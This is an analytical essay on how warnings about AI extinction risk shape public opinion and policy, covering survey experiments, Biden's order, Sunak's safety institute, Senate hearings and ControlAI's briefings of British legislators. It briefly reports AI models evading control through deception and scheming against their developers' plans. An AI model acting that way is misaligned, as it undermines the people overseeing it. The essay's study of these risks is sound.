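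*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is less careful and cites the result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The post rightly points out, in the study's favor, that Hoes had referred to the extinction warning online as "sci-fi doom", so any bias she had was against the side her result helped. To show that institutions are distracted, though, critics would need evidence that the money or the hearings would otherwise have gone to present harms. The $336 million does not establish that, since a donor who cares mostly about the far future might otherwise have spent it on preventing pandemics rather than on audits for bias.

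### Emails to state legislators

Hoes and Gilardi's participants were members of the public who took surveys online. Politicians are much harder to experiment on, because they are few and busy. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email nearly all the state legislators in the United States, more than 7,300 offices in total (Schiff and Schiff, 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*).

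Each office was randomly assigned one of six versions of the email. Two versions told a story, two offered expert information with a fact sheet, and two served as the control, only describing the think tank and linking to its website. Within each pair, one version was about technological competition and the other about ethics. The stories covered, for example, the growing rivalry between the United States and China and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). The researchers counted how many offices clicked through to read more, clicked to register for a webinar on AI, or attended it.

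Emails with expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control emails, and emails with stories raised it by 34 percent. (Their 2024 article puts the effect of stories at 30 percent.) They treat the two approaches as equally effective because the gap is too small to mean much. The ethical emails worked as well as the economic ones among legislators of both parties. Offices responded more in states that had not yet passed any AI law, and also in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions.

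These percentages are relative. If 50 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, a 34 percent increase would mean that only 67 of every 1,000 responded to the story. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT, when a legislator might never have received a message about AI. The examples concern rivalry with China and a wrongful arrest, so the results are weak evidence of how legislators respond to a warning about extinction.

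A click doesn't show a legislator's position, either. An aide may click because her boss is curious, or because he expects to oppose the think tank's proposal and wants to know what it is. He may never see the page. A click commits him to even less than a spoken reaction does, because nobody outside the office learns of it and nobody can hold him to it. Schiff and Schiff measured whether a message gets an office's attention, which matters a good deal to a campaigner with no contacts there but is weak evidence of how the legislator will vote.

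Researchers can measure legislators' positions directly if a legislature lets them in. The political scientist Adam Zelizer briefed randomly selected members of an unnamed Southern state legislature on real bills, then looked at what positions they took. The Niskanen Center's interview with him, *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, presents this research as an optimistic account of lawmakers who use what they learn. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) also examines how members take cues from colleagues and learn from group discussion. If members take cues from colleagues who were briefed, a briefing on AI could influence members who never attended it. No published experiment seems to have tried Zelizer's method with a bill on loss of control.

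Surveys of legislators are scarce as well. *How new issues become polarized*, a study by Daniel Schiff and co-authors of how partisanship takes hold on AI policy, surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and followed debates over enacted AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. The sample is fewer than 2 percent of the country's state legislators, and those who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in the subject than those who don't. The study can help explain why an issue that looked bipartisan might stop being so, but it cannot show how many legislators fear losing control of AI.

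### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people attended a public book talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares anonymous surveys from before and after the event. Kestin and Soares could match the two sets of answers for 89 people.

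The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. People picked one of seven ranges, and the researchers used the midpoint of each range to calculate averages. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same one. The size of the change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject.

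| Heard or read beforehand | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing at all.) The newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. Kestin and Soares take this rise as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. It might be, but people may also feel surer after listening to a fluent speaker for an hour, even if they haven't learned much. Kestin and Soares rightly call the downward movement among the experts tentative, since it comes from two people.

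The survey had no control group, so nobody knows how the same people would have answered after an hour on a different subject. Some of the change may come from the setting, because people who enjoyed Soares's talk may have wanted to give the answer he hoped for, even anonymously. Nearly a third of those who completed the first survey did not complete the second, and they may have been the least impressed. Even if the event caused the whole change, the effect of the talk can't be separated from that of Kestin's questions. Organizers could easily fix some of this by giving the second survey to a random half of the audience before the talk and to the other half after it.

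The audience had also chosen to come, so the change in their answers can't be projected onto the public. Self-selection does not explain the change itself, since the same people answered both times. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70 percent of American voters agreed with the same statement, and in a 2024 survey about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did. Someone who would not attend an event for a book with that title might have listened to the same hour and come away annoyed.

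### Comparing messages

None of these studies shows which warning a campaigner should use. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. It included three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and extinction. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly drawn messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

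Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about extinction did worst. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, although it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The messages about weapons appealed mostly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

Forced choices produce a clear ranking, but one of the 18 messages would finish last whether all of them made people more willing to act or none did. The test had no group that read nothing, so it can't show whether the extinction messages made people slightly more willing to act, had no effect or made them less willing. People are also not very good at predicting what will get them to act. And three messages are a small sample of a theme. A single line about an AI therapist sharply lowered the average for mental health, and a clumsy line about extinction could have lowered the average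 for extinction in the same way.

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, planned something closer to a real test. Its funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, proposed experiments with eight conditions each in Britain and the United States. The organization reportedly went on to randomly assign 3,467 British adults to read about different harms and measure their willingness to act. Extinction again came last, scoring 14 on an index where environmental harm scored 100 and job losses 58. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The two studies, which used different methods in different countries, therefore had similar results for extinction but not for jobs.

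How a writer presents a danger may matter as much as which danger it is. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a test of several stories about AI harms, most of them from news reports. The most compelling was a fictional story, set in the future, about one identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. So people can respond to a harm that hasn't happened yet, at least when the story is about a particular victim.

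Research on climate change suggests some caution about stories, however. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), 1,654 parents read either a factual climate report or a letter, sometimes personalized, from an imagined person in the future. The letters did no better than the report at raising support for climate policies or willingness to donate. *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) tested a short film on about 6,000 people, with far more success. Viewers looked up information about climate marches 54 percent more often and gave 19 percent more to lobbying organizations, while plain information about a new climate law had no such effect.

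The film showed people whose political campaigning leads to a law. It raised by half a standard deviation viewers' belief that government responds to citizens, compared with 0.07 for the information alone. That may be why the film worked and the letters did not, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. This explanation would fit the truck driver in Minnesota, who feared AI but saw nothing he could do about it, so a more frightening story probably wouldn't help him much.

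### How long a change of mind lasts

Hoes and Gilardi questioned each person in a single session, and Kestin and Soares collected their second survey the same evening. No published study of warnings about AI danger appears to have surveyed the same people again weeks later, so it is unclear how long the effects last.

Research on other subjects has found both short-lived and lasting persuasion. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, worked with a campaign for governor of Texas that randomized where and when its first ads ran. The ads moved voters strongly, but most of the effect was gone a week later. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably Reducing Transphobia*, found that doorstep conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Canvassers in Miami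 asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. They talked with a control group about recycling.

The voters in Miami did much of the thinking themselves, and that may be why the change held. Reading five headlines is more passive, like watching an advertisement. The Harvard evening falls somewhere in between, because the audience could ask questions but mostly listened. The people there whose views changed most were also those who had heard least about the subject, and Converse's work on non-attitudes is a reason to be cautious about those changes. A person with no settled view can be easy to persuade, and the next speaker, who for a politician might be a lobbyist, may change her mind back just as easily.

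Repetition could make up for some of the fading. Someone who follows a podcast hears the same worry for months from a person they trust, so studies of online creators may come closer to real life than single-session experiments do.

### Whether to open with extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues want governments to guard against the worst risks, including extinction, but think talking about extinction is a bad way to achieve this. They argue that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They add that warnings from famous scientists had been in the news for nearly three years without producing a mass movement. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the one-sentence statement of May 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported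 on teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

The search data are weaker than they look, because a frightened person is more likely to type "will AI kill us" than "AI regulation". The psychological reasons also face a counterexample, which the paper discusses in a footnote. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, reminded millions of Americans of their own deaths and still affected opinion and policy. According to the paper, people in 1983 could think of Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War, whereas nobody has lived through anything comparable with AI. That is plausible, but it implies that extinction is a poor message more because there is no example than because people fear death, and this could change if an example occurred.

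Campaigners who open with extinction can point to the headline experiments, in which the warning had some effect and reduced concern about present problems little or not at all. They can also point to the newcomers at Harvard and to ControlAI, a campaign group whose briefings about extinction persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back its cause publicly. Even Trippenbach and colleagues, who prefer a different message, call the 2023 statement the most successful effort so far at capturing public and media attention. Their preferred message also has a weakness, because people in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

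The two sides are partly talking about different audiences. The message tests measure what gets large numbers of people to sign or write something, and there is fairly good evidence against opening with extinction for that purpose. A legislator in a private meeting has half an hour, can ask questions, and has a job that partly involves thinking about disasters that haven't happened. Nobody has run a randomized test of the extinction message on legislators, so ControlAI's record is the best evidence available, but it has no control group.

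Legislators listen to voters, so the two audiences are connected. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, found that public discussion of AI draws policymakers' attention to AI, but not specifically to its ethics. A campaign about jobs may therefore get Congress to take up AI but lead only to a law about retraining. Trippenbach and colleagues expect pressure over everyday harms to grow into demand for rules on the larger risks. Their plan works only if people who join because of jobs or children later support limits on superintelligence, and nobody seems to have tracked whether they do.

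## Biden, Sunak and the US Senate in 2023

The best evidence of how national leaders respond to warnings about AI comes from 2023, when three of them heard much the same warnings within a few months. President Joe Biden and Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had trained as lawyers, and Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had worked in finance. Biden signed an executive order on AI, Sunak founded an institute to test AI models, and Schumer held private forums for senators.

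### The film at Camp David

Biden signed his order on October 30, 2023. He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents some power over private industry, to make leading AI developers share their safety test results with the government. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) lists many other provisions, including standards for testing AI before release, guidance on labeling AI-generated content, and measures on privacy, civil rights and workers. The order mentions loss of control only briefly, in its definition of the models it covered, where evading human control through deception is one of several examples of dangerous abilities.

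Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, led the work on the order, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. He told the Associated Press that he and Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David one weekend. The villain, a rogue AI called the Entity, sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. If Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, Reed said, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Two days after the signing, Fortune (2023) wrote that the film had "helped inspire" the order, but Reed had not said that, and his remark implied that Biden was worried before he saw it.

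The dates support Reed's version. Biden met civil society advocates in San Francisco in June 2023 and told them to take as long as they needed. The film didn't open in American cinemas until July 12. On July 21, Biden announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies, and the White House said it was already working on an executive order.

By the time Biden signed the order, his science advisers had discussed AI at two meetings and his Cabinet at two more. He had questioned technology executives and their critics at several gatherings. He thought the government had acted too late on social media, and told his staff that they could not move at "a normal government pace" on AI. Labor and civil rights groups were pressing the White House to deal with harms that AI was already causing, which helps explain why the order covered so much besides dangerous models.

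Demonstrations seem to have affected Biden more than the film did. Aides showed him fake pictures of himself and his dog, and he heard software turn three seconds of a person's voice into a fake conversation. Boak and O'Brien report that the possibility of such fake images and sounds led him to prioritize labeling in the order. He also worried that scammers would phone older people in the voice of a relative. No part of the order has a similar link to the film's rogue AI. The film may have made that idea more vivid to him, but he would almost certainly have signed the order even if he hadn't seen the film.

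### Reagan and *WarGames*

The case that a film influenced Ronald Reagan is much stronger. According to The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*, he watched *WarGames* on June 4, 1983, also at Camp David. In the film, a teenager breaks into the computers of NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. In the journalist Fred Kaplan's account, Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether anyone could really break into its most sensitive computers. A week later, Vessey told him the problem was much worse than he thought. Fifteen months of memos, working groups and studies followed, and on September 17, 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of the government's telecommunications and computers. The Modern War Institute at West Point also traces the directive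 to the film in its summary of a talk by Kaplan.

Unlike Biden, Reagan saw his film, *WarGames*, before the policy work began. He also came away with a specific question that the people around him could answer. Experts had worried about computer break-ins since the 1960s, and the film's writers had consulted one of them, Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the military. So an expert warning reached Reagan through the film.

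Still, the film probably doesn't deserve all the credit. In November 1983, while the studies were under way, Reagan signed a separate directive because foreign spies could intercept the calls of officials in and around Washington (Federation of American Scientists' *NSDD-113 on Security of Government Communications*). *WarGames* has nothing about tapped phones, so his staff had other reasons to work on telecommunications, which was half of NSDD-145's subject. The film better explains the other half, computers.

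The directive put the National Security Agency in charge of protecting computers across the government, including some that held only unclassified information. Members of Congress objected to giving a spy agency that much control over civilian data, and the Computer Security Act of 1987 made the agency now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) responsible for protecting civilian systems instead. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush replaced the directive with a narrower one. NIST kept its role, and in 2023 Biden gave it the job of developing safety standards for AI.

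### What Trump revoked and what he kept

Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. The Republican Party promised to repeal it in its 2024 platform, and Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. A president can cancel a predecessor's order without asking Congress. Biden's position still counts as durable by the definition used here, because he never gave up the policy himself.

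After the order, Biden's Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute inside NIST to test frontier models. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 but did not close it. By September 2026 the administration wanted federal agencies to review new models, and to do so before the British did.

### Sunak's speech and his institute

On May 24, 2023, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They said in a joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), that they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Six days later the three executives signed the one-sentence warning about extinction.

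Sunak's government had given £100 million to the Foundation Model Taskforce before the meeting, so the meeting can't explain that spending. The executives agreed to cooperate with the taskforce. The May statement links it to AI safety, but also to building up British AI and improving public services. By October, Sunak was presenting the entire £100 million as money for AI safety. The fund existed before the warnings peaked, and the main change over the summer was to its purpose.

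Sunak explained his reasoning on October 26 in a speech at the Royal Society, *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He said that in the "most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, and he read out the sentence about extinction. Then he told people not to lose sleep over it, because some experts thought it would never happen. He said leaders still had a responsibility to take the danger seriously and act, because the consequences would be severe and many of the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning. Sunak could not judge the danger himself, and he treated the developers' fear of their own product as evidence. Politicians rarely say so openly that they are following an elite cue.

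Sunak's proposals were milder than his warning. He said that companies should not be "marking their own homework", and announced an AI Safety Institute inside the government to test new models. But he refused to "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. The institute would therefore depend on companies choosing to share their models. Sunak said, correctly, that they had already given Britain privileged access, but they had done so voluntarily and could withdraw it.

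Some experts quoted in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* had the opposite complaint, that Sunak was paying too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to the harm AI was already doing. His speech only partly supports this. He also discussed fraud, child sexual abuse and bias, but he gave extreme risks a prominence that few heads of government had given them before.

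A week later Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak had also proposed a panel of experts, modeled on the one that reports on climate change. The panel was formed, and Yoshua Bengio led its first full report, which appeared in January 2025. Sunak also hoped that a reputation for safety would attract AI companies and jobs to Britain.

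Sunak lost the July 2024 general election to Labour, which had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. Neither Keir Starmer nor Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has introduced such a bill, although many parliamentarians back ControlAI's campaign. Starmer's government kept the AI Safety Institute, but in February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute and turned it toward crime and national security and away from bias.

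The institute has a considerable record under both names. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that its staff have found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release, that testers abroad use its software, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. It has attracted leading technical researchers even though it pays less than the companies. Sunak reached the fourth step on the scale of commitment when his government spent money, and his institute has now survived two changes of prime minister.

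### The Senate listens

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, opened the hearing by playing a recording of software imitating his voice. He later quoted a line Altman had written years earlier, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Altman at first replied about jobs. After another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong".

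Blumenthal read a warning about extinction aloud and immediately took it as a warning about unemployment. He seems to have interpreted an unfamiliar danger as one he already understood. Altman also asked Congress for an agency to license the most capable models, and by September Blumenthal had written a licensing plan with the Republican Josh Hawley.

Schumer wanted senators to learn about AI before they wrote laws. From September to December 2023 he held nine forums with executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights advocates, and kept the press and the public out. At the first one he asked the guests whether the government should regulate AI, and they all raised their hands. A forum in December dealt with "doomsday scenarios".

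In May 2024 Schumer published a roadmap with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. They called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI and left most of the rules to the Senate's committees. They also asked the committees to define artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work), estimate how likely it was and work out how dangerous it would be. A year after Altman's testimony, the four senators were still leaving the committees to judge whether the danger was real. They had reached the second step, a signed statement, but no comprehensive law followed.

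Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, went a little further. In September 2023 he heard Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, testify about the risks of advanced AI, and said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". In December 2024 he introduced a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. But he was about to retire, and the bill lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended.

The clearest Senate vote on AI since then came on July 1, 2025, when senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). In September 2026, negotiators from both parties were working on a federal AI law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would have given AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps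 against foreseeable harm. It would also have let the government block unsafe models and preempted state laws. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

Schumer may get another chance to pass AI legislation. On December 1, 2026, Senate Democrats again chose him as their leader, over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not said whether he supports one (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats in the new Senate, four short of the 60 votes most bills need, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Trump prefers the accord he signed with company heads in September, which relies mainly on voluntary measures such as safety audits (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing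 AI's worst harms*, 2026).

### The sponsored fellows

Some critics think people with an interest in the outcome had too much influence over what senators heard. In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of advisers funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created in 2022. Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had a Horizon fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity, and Blumenthal had one who had come straight from OpenAI.

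The critics were concerned partly about money. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who attended Schumer's first forum, feared that advisers who worried about catastrophe would push Congress toward licensing. She argued that only a few companies could meet the conditions for a license, so OpenAI and Anthropic would face less competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked in Biden's White House, was more worried that Congress would give AI only one burst of attention and might spend it on "speculative science fiction".

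Another objection applies even if the advisers were right. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on subjects in which their sponsors have a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, said people would want to know if a pro-Israel lobby paid for foreign policy staff through a foundation that looked independent.

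Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the program did not pursue particular policies, choose fellows for their views on AI risk or send them to particular offices. Politico, however, found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also said there that it valued "ideological diversity". Mike Levine, a spokesman for the foundation, denied that anyone was motivated by money. He said that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies and spare their smaller rivals. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had in fact come out against licensing that June. The senators' offices said that the senators made their own decisions, and Young's office added that its fellow mostly worked on biotechnology.

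Horizon's defenders also point out that Congress has very few people who understand the technology. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes Horizon as an answer to that shortage, after policymakers struggled to keep up with social media and the gig economy. Zwetsloot said permanent government experts would be better, partly because offices without them are vulnerable to corporate lobbyists. The shortage is a good reason to want advisers, but it doesn't settle who should pay them.

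Heinrich, Rounds and Young employed Horizon fellows, but in the roadmap they signed, they mostly asked for money and proposed no licensing plan. Hawley did support licensing, and Politico mentioned no Horizon fellow in his office. This suggests that critics who thought the fellows were steering policy toward the fear of extinction overestimated what an adviser can do. However, this is only a handful of offices, and a fellow can influence a senator in ways that never show in a document.

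The charge that companies used the warnings to protect themselves is harder to test. Altman asked for licensing in 2023, but in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. As a critic could argue, he may have wanted licensing only while some kind of law seemed likely. But if both his support for licensing and his opposition to it count as evidence of self-interest, it is hard to see what would count as evidence against it.

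Company influence is more plausible in Britain, where Sunak consulted the heads of the three laboratories, relied on their goodwill for access to models, and declined to regulate them. Biden also heard from unions and civil rights groups, and his order covered discrimination and workers' rights as well as dangerous models. For him, at least, worrying about one kind of harm did not mean neglecting the other. The complaint about disclosure doesn't depend on any of this, and a legislator who can't check a warning especially needs to know who is paying the person who explains it.

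### Why the institute lasted

Part of the answer is that an office takes more work to end than an order. Trump could revoke Biden's order immediately, and Schumer's forums ended on their own. To close the British institute, a prime minister would have to dismiss its researchers, end its arrangements with companies and explain the decision to the ministers who use its results. This fits Peters and Hogwood's remark about agencies.

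The American case supports this explanation better than a comparison between countries can, because the same president dealt with both kinds of policy. Trump revoked the order but kept the testing office in NIST under a new name. Legal protection does not seem to explain why the testing bodies survived in either country. Parliament never passed a law to establish the British institute, so any prime minister could have closed it.

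But the institute also faced less opposition than the order. Biden's order put obligations on powerful companies and included civil rights measures that many Republicans disliked, so his opponents campaigned against it and won. The institute can't make anyone do anything, so companies had little reason to fight it. Labour never promised to abolish it, and when ministers wanted it to concentrate on something else, they could change its name and priorities. Its survival is therefore weaker evidence of commitment than it seems, because nobody with power over it has tried hard to get rid of it.

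The institute has also been useful to leaders who had no part in creating it. On November 30, 2026, it published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) from its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. De Zoete had been Sunak's AI adviser in 2023. Burnham, who studied English at university, read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee. The directors believed, though "highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham could get this warning from the government's own researchers, whereas Sunak had to rely on the companies for his three years earlier.

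He had more than the letter to think about. Two days earlier he had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The week before, Britain's work and pensions ministry had been forced to take services offline by a cyberattack that he thought AI had assisted. He called it "unbelievable" how quickly the salience of AI had grown since he took office in July. Like Sunak, he said he did not want to be alarmist.

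Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an agreement on human control of AI when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027 (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The October budget had already included an extra £120 million for the institute (AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), so the money came before the letter, as it had come before the meeting with executives in 2023. A skeptic could fairly say that the institute has a reason to sound concerned, because its budget grows with concern about AI. But unlike most people who warn politicians about AI, its researchers can examine the models themselves.

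The British testers can examine new models only while the AI companies let them. In September 2026 the White House asked the companies to withhold new models from the testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the testers regained access after 17 days, but the British government had no legal power to require it.

A House of Commons committee wants to change this. It has called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and listed ten weaknesses in the current arrangements, including the lack of any legal right to examine models, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The institute would continue to supply technical evidence, while a separate regulator could pause dangerous training and delay or forbid a model's release. A regulator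 that used those powers would probably face the kind of opposition that Biden's order met and the institute has so far avoided.

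## ControlAI's briefings of legislators in Britain and abroad

Ordinary legislators mostly hear about AI from whoever asks them for a meeting. In Britain, one such group is ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. It began briefing legislators on extinction risk in late 2024 (its own accounts give September, November or December). By February 2026 it had held more than 140 briefings in Britain, and more than 100 legislators publicly supported its campaign.

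### How the briefings worked

García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the first months of this work, up to mid-May 2025. She and her colleagues at ControlAI met more than 70 legislators. Just over a third were from the House of Commons, a similar share were from the House of Lords, and the rest were from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

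At first she looked for people with a known interest in AI. This was slow, so she began writing to strangers. More of them agreed to meet than she had expected. If someone didn't answer, she wrote again, sometimes many times. Nobody got angry, and a few people thanked her. At the end of a meeting she tried to ask whether a colleague might be interested too.

She estimates that 80 to 85 percent of the people she met were only somewhat familiar with AI and had mostly used ChatGPT for small jobs, such as help with a speech. A member of the Commons typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords have none. Several legislators told her that technology companies often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks. They also liked having somewhere to ask "silly questions".

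Briefings lasted about 45 minutes. García Martínez avoided claiming on her own authority that AI could kill everyone, because the legislator would ask how, and she would have to prove it. She showed the legislator the one-sentence statement of May 2023 and let them read the list of signatories. Some legislators remarked that even Bill Gates had signed it. Once the names had made an impression, she asked what was worrying these people, then explained.

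She kept the explanation simple enough for a legislator to repeat to a constituent. She told them that AI is "grown, not built", meaning that engineers train it, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has guessed that people understand perhaps 3 percent of how it works. Even so, companies are making AI more autonomous, and researchers have found that some models are capable of scheming. She then pointed out that nobody may open a bridge or sell a drug without showing that it is safe, and asked why AI should be different. She also brought newspaper articles, which legislators often asked to keep, and a poll ControlAI had run with YouGov, in which 87 percent of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems safe before releasing them.

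Some people argued back. One staff member said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones". A parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks. García Martínez suggests asking such a person whether boards always prevent harm. Others assumed that an AI would have to be conscious or evil to scheme, but it only has to work out that its developers' plan is not the best way to reach its goals.

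The most discouraged asked how a government that couldn't get suicide videos off the internet would manage something this powerful. She answered that this is why governments must act before companies release the technology. That is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't explain how the same government would enforce a ban. Another parliamentarian stopped a later briefing halfway through to ask what anyone could do about the problem, and ControlAI's staff learned to suggest practical steps sooner.

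### What the supporters signed

At the end of a briefing, ControlAI asked the legislator to support a short statement, which it publishes with supporters' names in its *Campaign Statement*. Supporters note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They credit specialized AI with helping growth, innovation and public services, but say that superintelligent AI systems "would compromise national and global security". They say that Britain can get the benefits and limit the risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

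Legislators supported ControlAI's statement, though people had warned the group that none would back anything so strongly worded. But the statement is easier to sign than it looks. Supporters only have to accept that eminent people have warned that AI could cause human extinction, which is a matter of record, and needn't believe the warning themselves. The claim about security is bolder, but it doesn't mention deaths. The demand for regulation was also safe for Labour members because their party had already promised it. The statement doesn't call for a ban on superintelligence, which is ControlAI's goal.

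### How many signed

By May 5, 2026, 125 legislators had signed, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the two Houses, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. The post's two writers belong to a community that works with ControlAI, and they disclose this conflict of interest.

ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings in Britain by then. Of the legislators who were not yet supporters when they met ControlAI, 48.5 percent signed. Dividing the 125 supporters by 160 meetings gives 78 percent, which overstates the effect of the meetings because some people signed without one. If all 160 meetings were with different legislators who were not yet supporters, about 78 of them signed afterwards, and the other 47 or so supporters, more than a third of the total, signed before any briefing.

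Emails from the public explain few of those signatures. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent legislators more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza credits them with only five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Some of the other legislators may have signed because a colleague had.

The meetings' overall success rate also rose, from one in three in May 2025 to nearly one in two a year later. That implies a rate of about 60 percent for the meetings in between, unless some people briefed by May 2025 signed later. Practice may have improved the pitch, but signing is also easier when a hundred others already have.

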